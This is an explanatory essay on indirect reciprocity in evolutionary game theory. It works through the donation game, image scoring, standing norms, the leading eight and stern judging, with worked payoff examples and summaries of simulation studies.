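# Indirect reciprocity: reputation, the rules for judging others, and the cost of observing them

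## How reputation can repay help given to strangers

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which someone who helps another person is helped in return by third parties who know about it, not by the recipient. Someone who helps a stranger gives something up but gains a reputation for helpfulness, which later leads other people to help them. Evolutionary biologists use the idea to explain why humans, unlike bees or termites, cooperate on a large scale with non-relatives. Economists use it to explain trade between people who will never deal with each other again. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) gives the auction site eBay as an everyday example. After each sale, the buyer and seller stated whether they were satisfied, each statement could change the other's score by one point, and anyone could look up the ratings from the past twelve months.

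Direct reciprocity, the more familiar kind, is the exchange of favours between two people who meet repeatedly. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares it to barter and compares indirect reciprocity to an economy with money, where reputation is the currency. Someone with a reputation for helping can receive help from people he has never met, provided that they have some way of learning about his reputation.

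### The donation game

Most of the theory is based on the donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. If b = 3 and c = 1, helping leaves the donor 1 worse off but raises the two players' combined payoff by 2.

If both players choose at once, each as donor to the other, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest. Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, write out its payoffs, which with these numbers come to the following for the player who chooses the row:

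| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing earns 1 more in either column, so a player who cares only about this encounter refuses. Two such players get 0 each when they could have had 2 each.

The same thing happens in a whole population when nobody knows anybody's past. Suppose that i of N players always help and the rest never do. By Nowak's formulas, a helper earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average and a refuser earns bi/(N − 1). With 100 players split evenly, that is about 0.48 for helpers and 1.52 for refusers. Refusers earn c + b/(N − 1) more than helpers whatever the mixture, so if successful strategies spread, through inheritance or imitation, the helpers eventually disappear. As they do, the average payoff, (b − c)i/N, falls from 2 when everyone helps to 0 when nobody does.

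Repeated meetings can prevent this. If the probability w that the same two players meet again exceeds c/b, each has reason to keep the other's goodwill. Strangers lack that reason, and the obvious substitutes work badly. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund consider players who cooperate until somebody cheats them and then refuse everyone. The original cheater suffers only after many rounds, and a lot of innocent players suffer first. If players instead stop helping at the first refusal anywhere in the population, a single mistake ends cooperation for all. The others can penalise the cheater alone only if they know who cheated.

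### How a reputation travels

Suppose that Ana meets Ben, who needs help, and gives up 1 unit so that he gains 3. Cleo sees this, concludes that Ana is good, and tells Dan. Later Ana needs help herself, and Dan can give it. He has never dealt with her, but he has heard that she is good, so he gives up 1 unit and she gains 3. Ana is now 2 units ahead, although Ben has returned nothing. Dan helps her because other people may be watching, and their opinion of him will matter the next time he needs help.

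This cycle depends on two rules. An assessment rule determines whether an observer gives a donor a good or bad reputation for an act; Cleo applied one when she judged Ana. An action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations involved; Dan applied one when he paid. Together they make up a social norm. The rules can differ a good deal between societies or models. For example, assessment rules differ on whether Dan would lose his good reputation by refusing to help a notorious cheat.

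Nearly every model includes three kinds of player. Unconditional cooperators always help, defectors never help, and discriminators help only recipients they see as good. A good reputation is useful only because discriminators respond to it.

Models also differ in whether everyone holds the same opinion of a person. Under public assessment they do, so a community of 100 has 100 reputations. Under private assessment each observer forms a separate opinion, so the same community has close to 10,000 reputations, and Ana can be good in Cleo's eyes but bad in somebody else's. An assessment error occurs when an observer assigns the opposite of the reputation the rule prescribes, and models usually give it a fixed probability. Donors can also make errors when they intend to help but fail, for instance because they lack the resources.

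### Where the idea came from

In 1971, in the paper that introduced reciprocal altruism, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers wrote that people may respond to a kindness by being kind to a third person. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, trace the idea from Trivers to the biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term "indirect reciprocity". Alexander also made the much broader claim that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, in which the members of a group continually reassess one another.

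Trivers's 1971 remark describes a kind of help that later writers distinguish from help based on reputation. Someone who passes on help he has just received acts on his own experience and needs to know nothing about the next recipient. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund call this upstream reciprocity, and they call helping those who have helped others downstream reciprocity. Upstream help is easier to exploit because defectors receive it as readily as anyone. In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled indirect reciprocity with players arranged in loops, so that a favour could return to the person who began it. Cooperation survived only where the loops were small, closed and long-lasting. Nowak and Sigmund attribute this result to the model's lack of reputations.

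The economist Robert Sugden had already described a kind of reputation in a 1986 book. In his game, a randomly chosen player needs help in each round and all the others can contribute, which makes the arrangement a form of mutual insurance. Everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by helping others who are in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not harm a player's own standing. Six years later, the economist Michihiro Kandori analysed community enforcement, in which the community penalises an offender whom the victim will never meet again. Each player in his scheme carries a label showing for how many more rounds others should refuse to help them. If everybody follows the scheme, nobody gains by departing from it, and the effect of a mistake wears off once the penalty has run its course. The scheme seems to need an institution that keeps the labels accurate,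 as Nowak and Sigmund pointed out in 2005.

In their own 1998 models, strategies competed over many generations, without rational players or such an institution. The models used an assessment rule now called image scoring, which counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. From a simplified version of the models, they derived a condition that has been the starting point for the theory since.

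### The basic condition

In a large population of discriminators who have all helped so far, everybody has a good reputation. In each round, every player acts once as donor and once as recipient, with different partners. Everybody therefore gives and receives help, and each player earns b − c per round, or 2 if b = 3 and c = 1.

Now add one defector. He never pays c. Whether he receives b depends on whether the donor he meets knows his reputation, and q is the probability that the donor does. A donor who knows refuses him. A donor who does not know gives him the benefit of the doubt and helps. The defector therefore earns b(1 − q) per round. The discriminators do better if

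b − c > b(1 − q),

which simplifies to bq > c, or

q > c/b.

A defection saves the cost c and forfeits the benefit b with probability q, and cooperation holds when the expected loss is larger than the saving. In the example q has to exceed one third. If donors recognise the defector a fifth of the time he earns 2.4 and his strategy spreads; if they recognise him half of the time he earns 1.5 and it dies out. (The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule for altruism between relatives, with q in the place of relatedness.)

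The comparison assumes that the defector already has a bad reputation, but he starts life without one, so he can receive some help before anyone has seen him refuse to give it. Nowak and Sigmund include this early help in their fuller model, where each player is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in a given round. This halves both payoffs and leaves the inequality unchanged, but the model also requires the average number of rounds in a lifetime to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, the two requirements are as follows.

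| Probability q of knowing the reputation | Defector's payoff per round, against 2 for a discriminator | Average rounds per lifetime must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 | no number is enough |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

Just above one third, then, cooperation is possible only for players who interact very often. At q = 0.35 the requirement is 41 rounds.

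The model assumes that discriminators trust people they know nothing about. Nowak and Sigmund tested this assumption by letting two sorts of discriminator compete, one readier than the other to help an unknown recipient in the first round. The readier sort loses c more often in that round, but it also enters the second round with a good reputation more often, and other discriminators then help it, which is worth b. It wins whenever discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, which is a third here. Selection therefore favours trusting strangers wherever indirect reciprocity works at all.

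A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can outperform it. Discriminators are stable against defectors when q and the number of rounds are high enough, but this doesn't explain how they become common in the first place. A discriminator among defectors wastes help on those he fails to recognise, and only other discriminators reward him for it. The payoffs in the 1998 model imply that, when lives are long and knowledge is incomplete, discriminators outdo defectors only if their share of the population exceeds c/(bq), and that defectors take over below that share. At q = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds.

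Unconditional cooperators pose a slower threat. Among discriminators they also earn b − c, so selection does not remove them, and their numbers can drift upward until there are enough of them to sustain defectors.

### What the condition leaves out

The derivation assumes that nobody makes mistakes, so every resident has a good name and discriminators never refuse one another. If errors leave a share m of residents with a bad name at any moment, a resident gives and receives less often and earns (b − c)(1 − qm), and the condition becomes q > c/(b − m(b − c)). When a fifth of residents have a bad name, the threshold rises modestly, from 0.33 to about 0.38. But m can grow, because discriminators refuse people with undeserved bad names in public. If observers count every refusal as bad, a discriminator who does this gets a bad name too, and others then refuse him.

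The derivation also doesn't allow for disagreement about reputations. Dan may refuse to help Eve because he thinks she is bad, while Cleo, who thinks Eve is good, sees the refusal as unjustified and lowers her opinion of Dan. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) report that a strategy that excuses refusals to help bad players can withstand errors of perception when the whole population shares one opinion of each player. When opinions are private, the same errors can undermine cooperation. The single number q cannot capture this disagreement because it measures only how often donors have an opinion.

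The model also leaves out the time it takes to watch other people or ask around about them. If spending that time lowered a discriminator's payoff, an unconditional cooperator who never looked would do slightly better than the discriminator instead of equally well.

Even the meaning of q depends on the model. For Nowak and Sigmund it is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score at the moment of deciding. Lee and colleagues let q be the chance that an observer sees a given interaction and updates an opinion that otherwise persists. In their model, where reputation and help both vary continuously between 0 and 1, a low q only delays the point at which opinions settle, and it drops out of the condition for stability altogether. Starting from full cooperation, and for small departures from the prevailing norm, they find instead that

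b/c > (1 − A<sub>x</sub>)/(A<sub>y</sub>B<sub>y</sub>).

Here A<sub>y</sub> measures how strongly a donor's actions affect his reputation, B<sub>y</sub> how strongly a person's reputation affects the help he receives, and A<sub>x</sub> how far a donor's old reputation carries over into the new one. If nothing carries over and both effects have full strength, the condition is met whenever b is larger than c. If both have half strength, still with nothing carried over, b/c must exceed 4, so the example with b = 3 and c = 1 does not meet the condition however many people are watching. On this account the assessment rule matters at least as much as the supply of information, and q > c/b gives no basis for choosing between assessment rules.

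## Image scoring, which judges the act alone

Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help a notorious cheat damages the refuser's standing as much as refusing to help a generous neighbour. The rule is easy to apply, and the first simulations of it produced cooperation. But it penalises discriminators, who limit defection by refusing to help defectors. Theorists have argued since 1998 about whether cooperation can survive this penalty.

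### The 1998 simulations

In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, each of 100 players starts life with a score of 0. Helping raises the donor's score by one point and refusing lowers it by one, within limits of −5 and +5. The recipient's score stays the same. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps whenever the recipient's score is at least k. A player with k = −5 helps everybody, and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as he has refused.

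In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, which gave each player 2.5 encounters on average. The benefit was 1 and the cost 0.1. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited k but not the score. The population started with a random mix of strategies. After 150 generations almost all players had k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers, and after 166 no other strategy remained.

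Cooperation did not last once Nowak and Sigmund added mutation. They gave each offspring a 0.001 probability of adopting a random strategy, raised the number of pairs to 300 and ran the simulation for ten million generations. The population kept cycling between cooperation and defection. Indulgent strategies such as k = −5 became common by drift, as unconditional cooperators can in the basic model. Defectors then spread at their expense until discriminators displaced the defectors. When Nowak and Sigmund left out unconditional cooperators, the cooperative periods lasted much longer.

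Their companion paper shows when defectors can invade. Suppose that everyone lives for exactly two rounds, discriminators help everybody in the first, and b = 3 and c = 1. If discriminators make up more than two thirds of a population without defectors, any defectors who appear die out at once. If discriminators make up less than half, defectors take over. Between these values, defectors spread for a while by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, but the discriminators' share also grows, and once it is large enough the defectors disappear. The failed invasion leaves more discriminators than before. Frequent invasions therefore protect cooperation, because defectors win only if they are absent long enough for the discriminators' share to drift from above two thirds to below one half.

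Nowak and Sigmund also limited what players could see. On average ten randomly chosen onlookers observed each encounter, and a player treated anyone he knew nothing about as having a score of 0. The share of the group that saw an encounter therefore fell from half in groups of 20 to a tenth in groups of 100. Cooperative strategies (those with k of 0 or less) made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although players had the same average number of encounters in each.

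### Why refusing a defector does not pay

Nowak and Sigmund pointed out in 1998 that a discriminator who refuses to help a low-scoring player lowers his own score. They thought discriminators could still succeed, and that the rule had the advantage of demanding less of players than one that excuses justified refusals. In 2001 the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein challenged the model, arguing that if a good score is valuable, a player has a reason to protect it by helping even defectors.

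A population of 60% discriminators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 20% defectors shows the difficulty. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and let each player act once as donor and once as recipient in every round. Everyone knows everyone else's last act, nobody makes mistakes, and a player is good if he helped the last time he was a donor. A discriminator is then good if his last recipient was good. That recipient was a good discriminator with probability 0.6g, where g is the proportion of discriminators who are good, or an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.2. So

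g = 0.6g + 0.2,

which gives g = 0.5. Half of the discriminators have a bad score at any moment, although they have only followed their rule.

| | Probability of giving help | Probability of receiving help | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Unconditional cooperators do best. When a discriminator refuses a bad recipient, he saves 1 but gets a bad score. The 60% of donors who discriminate will then refuse him in the next round, so he loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. He would be 0.8 better off helping. Because he meets a bad recipient half of the time, his payoff is 0.4 lower than the unconditional cooperator's.

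The same calculation applies to a good recipient, because image scoring gives the donor equal credit for helping good and bad players. If discriminators make up less than c/b of the population, here one third, a donor loses by helping anyone, so defectors do best. Above one third, a donor gains by helping everyone, so unconditional cooperators do best. As long as there are bad players, helping only the good is never the most profitable strategy, whatever the share of discriminators.

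In this example, selection first removes the defectors. Discriminators earn 1.0, the same as the population average, so their share stays at 60% while unconditional cooperators replace the defectors. After that, only drift changes the shares, and defectors can return once the discriminators' share falls below one third.

Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur. Errors give some players bad scores even when there are no defectors, so discriminators keep refusing to help them and losing their own good scores. This gives unconditional cooperators a steady advantage, so they no longer depend on chance to spread.

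Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, give payoff formulas for this case. Suppose that one in ten attempts to help fails, and that the population consists of 60% discriminators and 40% unconditional cooperators. With b = 3, c = 1 and everyone's score known, unconditional cooperators earn 1.64 per round, discriminators 1.52 and a rare defector 1.08. The discriminators' share falls until it reaches

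c/(brq),

where r is the probability that an attempt to help succeeds and q the probability of knowing a recipient's score. In the example this is 37%. All three strategies earn 1.7 at that point, and if the share of discriminators falls any further, defectors take over.

The three payoffs coincide because a discriminator's lead over a defector always equals an unconditional cooperator's lead multiplied by the probability that the discriminator tries to help. If one lead is zero, so is the other. Brandt and Sigmund found the same result for any distribution of lifetimes. It also held when strategies had different error rates, when discriminators refused strangers, and when they helped bad recipients to repair their own bad scores.

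Leimar and Hammerstein's own simulations were somewhat more favorable to image scoring, which could persist in them, but only if random drift was very strong or the cost of helping was very low. Nowak and Sigmund had set that cost at a tenth of the benefit. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, raised the cost to half the benefit and again found cycles, with players cooperating in about 52% of encounters.

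Roberts also criticises Leimar and Hammerstein for letting scores accumulate over a lifetime while each player's threshold stayed fixed. A player whose score is well above other people's thresholds can then refuse help for a while at no risk, which Roberts considers an artefact. Scores also accumulated in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, which included strategies that exploit this. When players could consider their own scores as well as the recipient's, the most common strategy under full information was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, but only while the player's own score was below 1. Players helped in 55% of encounters in that simulation. But the objection to image scoring doesn't depend on accumulation, because only the last act counts in the 60/20/20 population.

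The model of learning agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) avoids the problem by having agents always refuse bad recipients. It examines whether agents under image scoring can learn to help good ones. Its formulas imply that an agent benefits from helping a good recipient if γbq > c, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. This is the basic condition q > c/b, adjusted for impatience. Refusing a bad recipient has the same value in the model as refusing a good one, so if agents were free to help bad recipients, they would benefit from doing so under the same condition.

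### Acquaintances that accumulate with age

Panchanathan and Boyd had assumed that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability. M. A. Fishman then showed that if everyone plays the same number of rounds, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can resist defectors after all. Brandt and Sigmund considered both assumptions unrealistic, because outside the laboratory people join a population at different times and deal with others of all ages. When they staggered the players' arrivals, the mixture could no longer resist defectors, even if everyone had the same lifespan.

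Their solution is to let people's knowledge of others grow with age. They adapted the idea from a model by Mojdeh Mohtashemi and Lik Mui, in which a person who receives help also gains the donor's acquaintances. An older discriminator then recognises more bad recipients than a younger one and refuses more often. Let q be the average probability of knowing a recipient's score, and let s be the average of what players knew one round earlier, counting newcomers as having known nothing. Discriminators and unconditional cooperators do equally well when the discriminators' share is

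c/(brs).

If the share of discriminators drops below this value, they earn more than unconditional cooperators and recover. If it rises above, they earn less. Selection now maintains the mixture, which it could not do when q was the same at every age.

The mixture can exist only if s is larger than c/(br), so people have to be fairly well informed on average. The first round must also make up only a small part of a lifetime, because nobody can tell a helper from a defector in that round. And discriminators have to be common at the start, since a population of defectors is also stable.

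Suppose that everyone lives for ten rounds and knows a tenth of the scores in the first round, two tenths in the second, and so on up to all of them in the tenth. One in ten attempts to help fails, and b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Then q = 0.55 and s = 0.45, and the mixture contains 82% discriminators and 18% unconditional cooperators. A rare defector earns only 0.09 per round less than either type, and defectors earn more than unconditional cooperators if the discriminators' share falls below about 75%.

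The formulas also imply that growing knowledge rescues image scoring only if older players have less to lose from a bad score. A refusal hurts a player only if he lives to be a recipient again. With a fixed lifespan, a refusal in the last round does him no harm, and growing knowledge moves more of the refusals to that round. If the probability of another round is the same at every age, as Panchanathan and Boyd assumed, a late refusal is as risky as an early one. In that case s is q multiplied by this probability, the three strategies earn the same at the supposed equilibrium, and defectors can invade as before.

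Brandt and Sigmund mention a reversed version of their model, in which people's circle of acquaintances shrinks with age and discriminators refuse strangers. In both versions people become less generous as they get older. They also defend image scoring more generally, on the grounds that refusing a defector is a form of costly punishment, and in many experiments people are willing to pay to punish. That may explain why real people refuse defectors, but it doesn't make the strategy profitable in the model.

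The age-based model has not changed the general view of image scoring. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* reports the model's result without objection, but ten years after Brandt and Sigmund's paper, Roberts still described the loss of reputation from refusing to help defectors as the rule's "Achilles heel". *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls the rule evolutionarily unstable because unconditional cooperators invade and defectors then exploit them. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) similarly states that discriminators using the rule can resist defectors but not other strategies. Some other ways of using only a record of past acts, however, do support cooperation.

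### Looking for a better recipient

In the models above, a donor who meets a bad recipient can only help or refuse. Roberts proposed a different solution, which lets the donor pass over a bad recipient and look for somebody else in the group with a good score. If he finds and helps such a person, he avoids the defector and keeps his own good score.

Roberts simulated 10,000 players in groups of 100, with b = 2 and c = 1. Each player's score depended only on their last act. Cooperation rose from about 52% with random pairing to 96% with partner choice, and the average score of those who received help rose from −0.13 to 0.92 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recipients were hardly better than average with random pairing because the population kept passing through phases in which many players helped indiscriminately.

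These figures apply when everyone who can choose a partner does. When Roberts let partner choice evolve alongside the thresholds, about half of the players became choosy and cooperation averaged 88%, with occasional invasions by defectors. Partner choice also works less well when there are few people to choose from. In groups of four, cooperation fell to 71% and the cycles returned.

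## Standing and the leading eight, which excuse justified refusals

A donor who cannot choose his partner will sometimes meet a defector, and under image scoring he damages his own reputation if he refuses to help. Sugden's 1986 rule avoided this because observers considered whom the donor had refused. Under simple standing, the plainest version of this idea, a donor gets a bad reputation only if he refuses a good recipient, and any other act gives him a good one. Refusing a bad recipient is therefore a justified refusal and leaves the donor with a good reputation.

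### The same population under simple standing

Take again the population of 60% discriminators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 20% defectors, with b = 3, c = 1, full information and no mistakes. Discriminators and unconditional cooperators never refuse a good recipient, so they are always good. A defector becomes bad when he refuses a good recipient, but simple standing makes him good again if the next person he refuses is bad. Only defectors are ever bad, so the proportion d of defectors who are good satisfies

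d = 0.2(1 − d),

which gives one in six.

| | Probability of giving help | Probability of receiving help | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | 0.83 | 0.8 | 1.57 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Discriminators earned 1.0 under image scoring, and they do best once justified refusals are excused. Refusing a bad recipient saves them 1 and doesn't reduce their later payoffs, while refusing a good recipient would still lose them 1.8 on average in the next round. They therefore earn more by helping good recipients and refusing bad ones.

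Defectors also do better than before, because some of them acquire good reputations by refusing one another. A stricter rule prevents this by excusing a refusal only if the donor was already good. Defectors then stay bad permanently and receive help only from unconditional cooperators. Their probability of receiving help falls to 0.2, and the three payoffs become 1.6, 1.4 and 0.6. But observers must also know the donor's reputation to apply this rule.

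Discriminators earn more than unconditional cooperators only because they refuse to help bad players, so without defectors or mistakes the two types would again earn the same. Mistakes leave a few people with bad reputations at any moment, and under simple standing, discriminators gain by not helping them. Panchanathan and Boyd found in *A tale of two defectors* that standing is evolutionarily stable when errors occur. But the advantage can be very small. If one person in a hundred is bad, a discriminator earns only 0.01 more per round than an unconditional cooperator.

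### First-, second- and third-order rules

Theorists classify assessment rules by what the observer has to know. A first-order rule, such as image scoring, uses only the donor's act. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, as simple standing does. A third-order rule adds the donor's previous reputation, which the stricter version of standing requires. *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) studies fourth-order rules, which add the reputation that the recipient had before his present one.

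The number of possible rules grows quickly with their order. If acts and reputations can each take two values, a first-order rule covers two situations, so there are four such rules. There are 16 rules up to the second order, 256 up to the third and 65,536 up to the fourth.

### The search for stable norms

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 norms up to the third order, pairing each of the 256 assessment rules with each of 16 action rules. An action rule specifies whether a donor helps or refuses for each of the four combinations of his own reputation and the recipient's. Reputations were public, and everyone in a population followed the same norm.

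*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) derives the result again, using two tests that a norm must pass. First, the population must approach full cooperation as errors become rare. Second, when error rates are small but above zero, a rare player who follows any other action rule must earn less than everyone else. The second test keeps the assessment rule fixed because one dissenting observer has no influence on public opinion.

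The models include both failed attempts to help and assessment errors. Without errors, a population of good players would never contain anybody bad, so a rare player could ignore the norm's rules for dealing with bad players without changing anyone's payoff. Even very infrequent errors cause some players to be judged bad, so every rule affects payoffs.

Exactly eight norms pass both tests whenever b is larger than c. They are known as the leading eight, and they share five judgements.

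| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor's act | Donor's new reputation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Helps | Good | Maintains cooperation |
| Good | Good | Refuses | Bad | Identifies defectors |
| Bad | Good | Refuses | Bad | Identifies defectors |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good | Allows justified refusal |
| Bad | Good | Helps | Good | Allows apology and forgiveness |

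Under all of the leading eight, both good and bad donors should help good recipients, and good donors should refuse bad recipients. Image scoring isn't among the eight because it doesn't allow justified refusal.

The entries that the leading eight share follow from what a donor gains and loses. When almost everybody is good, good donors must refuse bad recipients, or nobody would have a reason to earn a good reputation. Some residents become bad by mistake, so good donors sometimes have to refuse. They must remain good afterwards, or bad reputations would spread.

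Suppose a good donor refuses a good recipient. He saves c but has a bad reputation until his next turn as donor, when he can restore it by helping. Players are donors and recipients equally often, so he misses the benefit b once on average in the meantime. With b = 3 and c = 1 he ends up 2 worse off, and the refusal is unprofitable whenever b exceeds c. A bad donor likewise gains by helping a good recipient, because he loses c but can expect to receive b before he is next a donor.

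Murase and Hilbe also found 16 norms in which a bad donor regains his reputation by refusing a good recipient. These norms require b to be more than twice c, because the offender loses b only once but saves c twice, when he first refuses and when he makes amends by refusing again.

### The three judgements that differ

The remaining three situations all involve a bad recipient. The judgement in each can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

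| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor should do for a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| **L2, consistent standing** | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| **L3, simple standing** | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| **L4** | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| **L5** | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
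| **L6, stern judging** | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| **L7, staying** | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| **L8, judging** | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it, because a bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping restores his own reputation and refusing does not. Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order norms of the eight, since their judgements don't depend on the donor's previous reputation. The other six are third-order norms.

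These differences affect stability mainly when information is scarce. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, placed players on random networks and introduced an unconditional defector about once every ten steps. All eight norms maintained high cooperation when information was complete. In one version, players learned about a stranger only from his neighbours but copied successful strategies from anywhere in the population. Norms L3 to L6 then failed if fewer than a quarter of the neighbours had witnessed an interaction, and they achieved almost full cooperation only above about 40%. The other four norms worked with less information. They never reward a bad donor for refusing another bad player, so they lack the loophole that raised the defectors' payoff to 0.9 above.

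Which norms succeed also depends on how reputations work. Murase and Hilbe let an act change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's, which produces 1,048,576 possible norms, or about half that number if norms that differ only in the labels good and bad count as one. They found 2,944 that are cooperative and stable. Under some of these, a good donor gets a bad reputation even for refusing a bad recipient. Such norms work because helping would also give him a bad reputation, so he does better to save the cost, and because the person he refuses becomes good. They need b to be more than twice c. Excusing justified refusals therefore requires the smallest benefit relative to cost, but a norm can also work if helping a bad recipient earns no better a reputation than refusing him.

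In *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, Murase, Kim and Baek (2022) added a neutral reputation between good and bad. They considered more than thirty billion possibilities and extracted four rules that successful norms have to satisfy. The leading eight are a special case of these rules.

### Which norms win when norms compete

A norm that is stable when everyone follows it may lose to other norms before it becomes common. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had one assessment rule of up to the third order, while its members could use any of the 16 action rules. In each generation, each member met every other member once, and the action rules of those who earned more became more common. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The tribe with the higher average payoff was more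 likely to win, and the loser's assessment rule then shifted towards the winner's, one judgement at a time.

The researchers ran 500 simulations for each value of b. Stern judging became the dominant rule under every kind of conflict they used, even though the tribes could have developed more complicated rules. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter one choice is good and the other bad, and a single good act restores a reputation.

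The 60/20/20 population suggests a further reason. Under stern judging, an unconditional cooperator gets a bad reputation whenever he helps somebody bad. Discriminators are still always good, but only 80% of unconditional cooperators and 20% of defectors are good at any moment. The payoffs are 1.6 for discriminators, 1.04 for unconditional cooperators and 0.96 for defectors. Discriminators therefore lead unconditional cooperators by 0.56, more than three times as much as under simple standing. This makes unconditional cooperators much less likely to become common by drift and allow defectors to invade.

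But in Pacheco and colleagues' model, rules succeed by benefiting the tribe. The tribe's members share one public opinion of each person and cannot choose how to judge one another. The result shows which rule makes a tribe prosper, but an individual observer might adopt a different one.

Stern judging also did well when Santos and colleagues extended the comparison to fourth-order norms. In each simulation, 50 players judged one another by a fixed norm and copied the strategies of those who earned more. The benefit was five times the cost, and the error probability was 1%. Under stern judging, players cooperated in more than 90% of encounters, a level that only about 0.2% of the 65,536 norms reached.

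Santos and colleagues measured the complexity of a norm by the number of terms in the shortest logical statement of when a donor is good. Image scoring needs one term, because the donor is good if he helped. Simple standing needs two, because he is good if he helped or if the recipient was bad. Stern judging needs four, because he is good if he helped and the recipient was good, or if he refused and the recipient was bad. The most complex norms need 32, but no norm more complex than stern judging produced more cooperation. Stern judging remained among the best when using complicated strategies lowered players' payoffs.

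Simple standing had supported cooperation when strategies could depend only on current reputations, but it did not in this larger comparison, where they could also depend on the recipient's earlier reputation. Under all the successful norms, but not under simple standing, a good donor loses his good reputation if he helps someone who is bad now and was bad before. Of the leading eight, only L2, L5, stern judging and L8 penalise this.

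The ranking changes under private assessment, when observers form their opinions independently. Murase and Hilbe (2024) used a supercomputer to let all third-order norms compete under this condition in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*. Of the 4,096 combinations, 2,080 are distinct, because swapping the labels good and bad turns most norms into a copy of another. Players could adopt any of these norms, including its assessment rule. In populations of 50 where everyone could meet everyone else, average cooperation stayed below 20%.

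Simple standing is stable in this setting once it is common, but it almost never replaces a population of defectors. While it is rare, most encounters are between defectors, many of whom gain good reputations by refusing to help each other. L1 can replace defectors because such refusals don't earn a good reputation under its rules. Unconditional cooperators can later replace L1 by drift, and defectors can then replace them. Stern judging fails because it amplifies disagreements between observers.

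When Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups, cooperation became almost complete over a wide range of conditions. People played within their own group and usually copied strategies from its members, only occasionally copying someone outside it. L1 and a close variant were especially successful. A few groups of defectors survived, and they kept unconditional cooperators from taking over everywhere else.

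Simple standing looks better in *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation*, which also assumes private opinions and errors but includes only the 16 second-order rules. When the simulations removed one rule at a time from a mixed population, established cooperation collapsed only without simple standing. For cooperation to emerge, the population needed simple standing, image scoring, and shunning, which approves only of helping good recipients. Stern judging was unnecessary at either stage.

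In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), two groups with different norms compete. In a constant environment, one norm usually takes over the population, and which one does depends on their initial shares. Favourable conditions help norms that perform well in encounters between the groups, while poor conditions help those that sustain cooperation within a group.

### What people look at

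Most acts do not show whether people use image scoring or standing, because both rules approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one. The rules disagree when a donor refuses someone who has refused others. Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski showed in 2000 that people who had been generous to others received more help from third parties, as expected under either rule.

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested image scoring against standing in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*. Image scoring described participants' behaviour more accurately, although theorists had already argued that standing was the better strategy. People seemed to hold a refusal against a donor even when it was justified.

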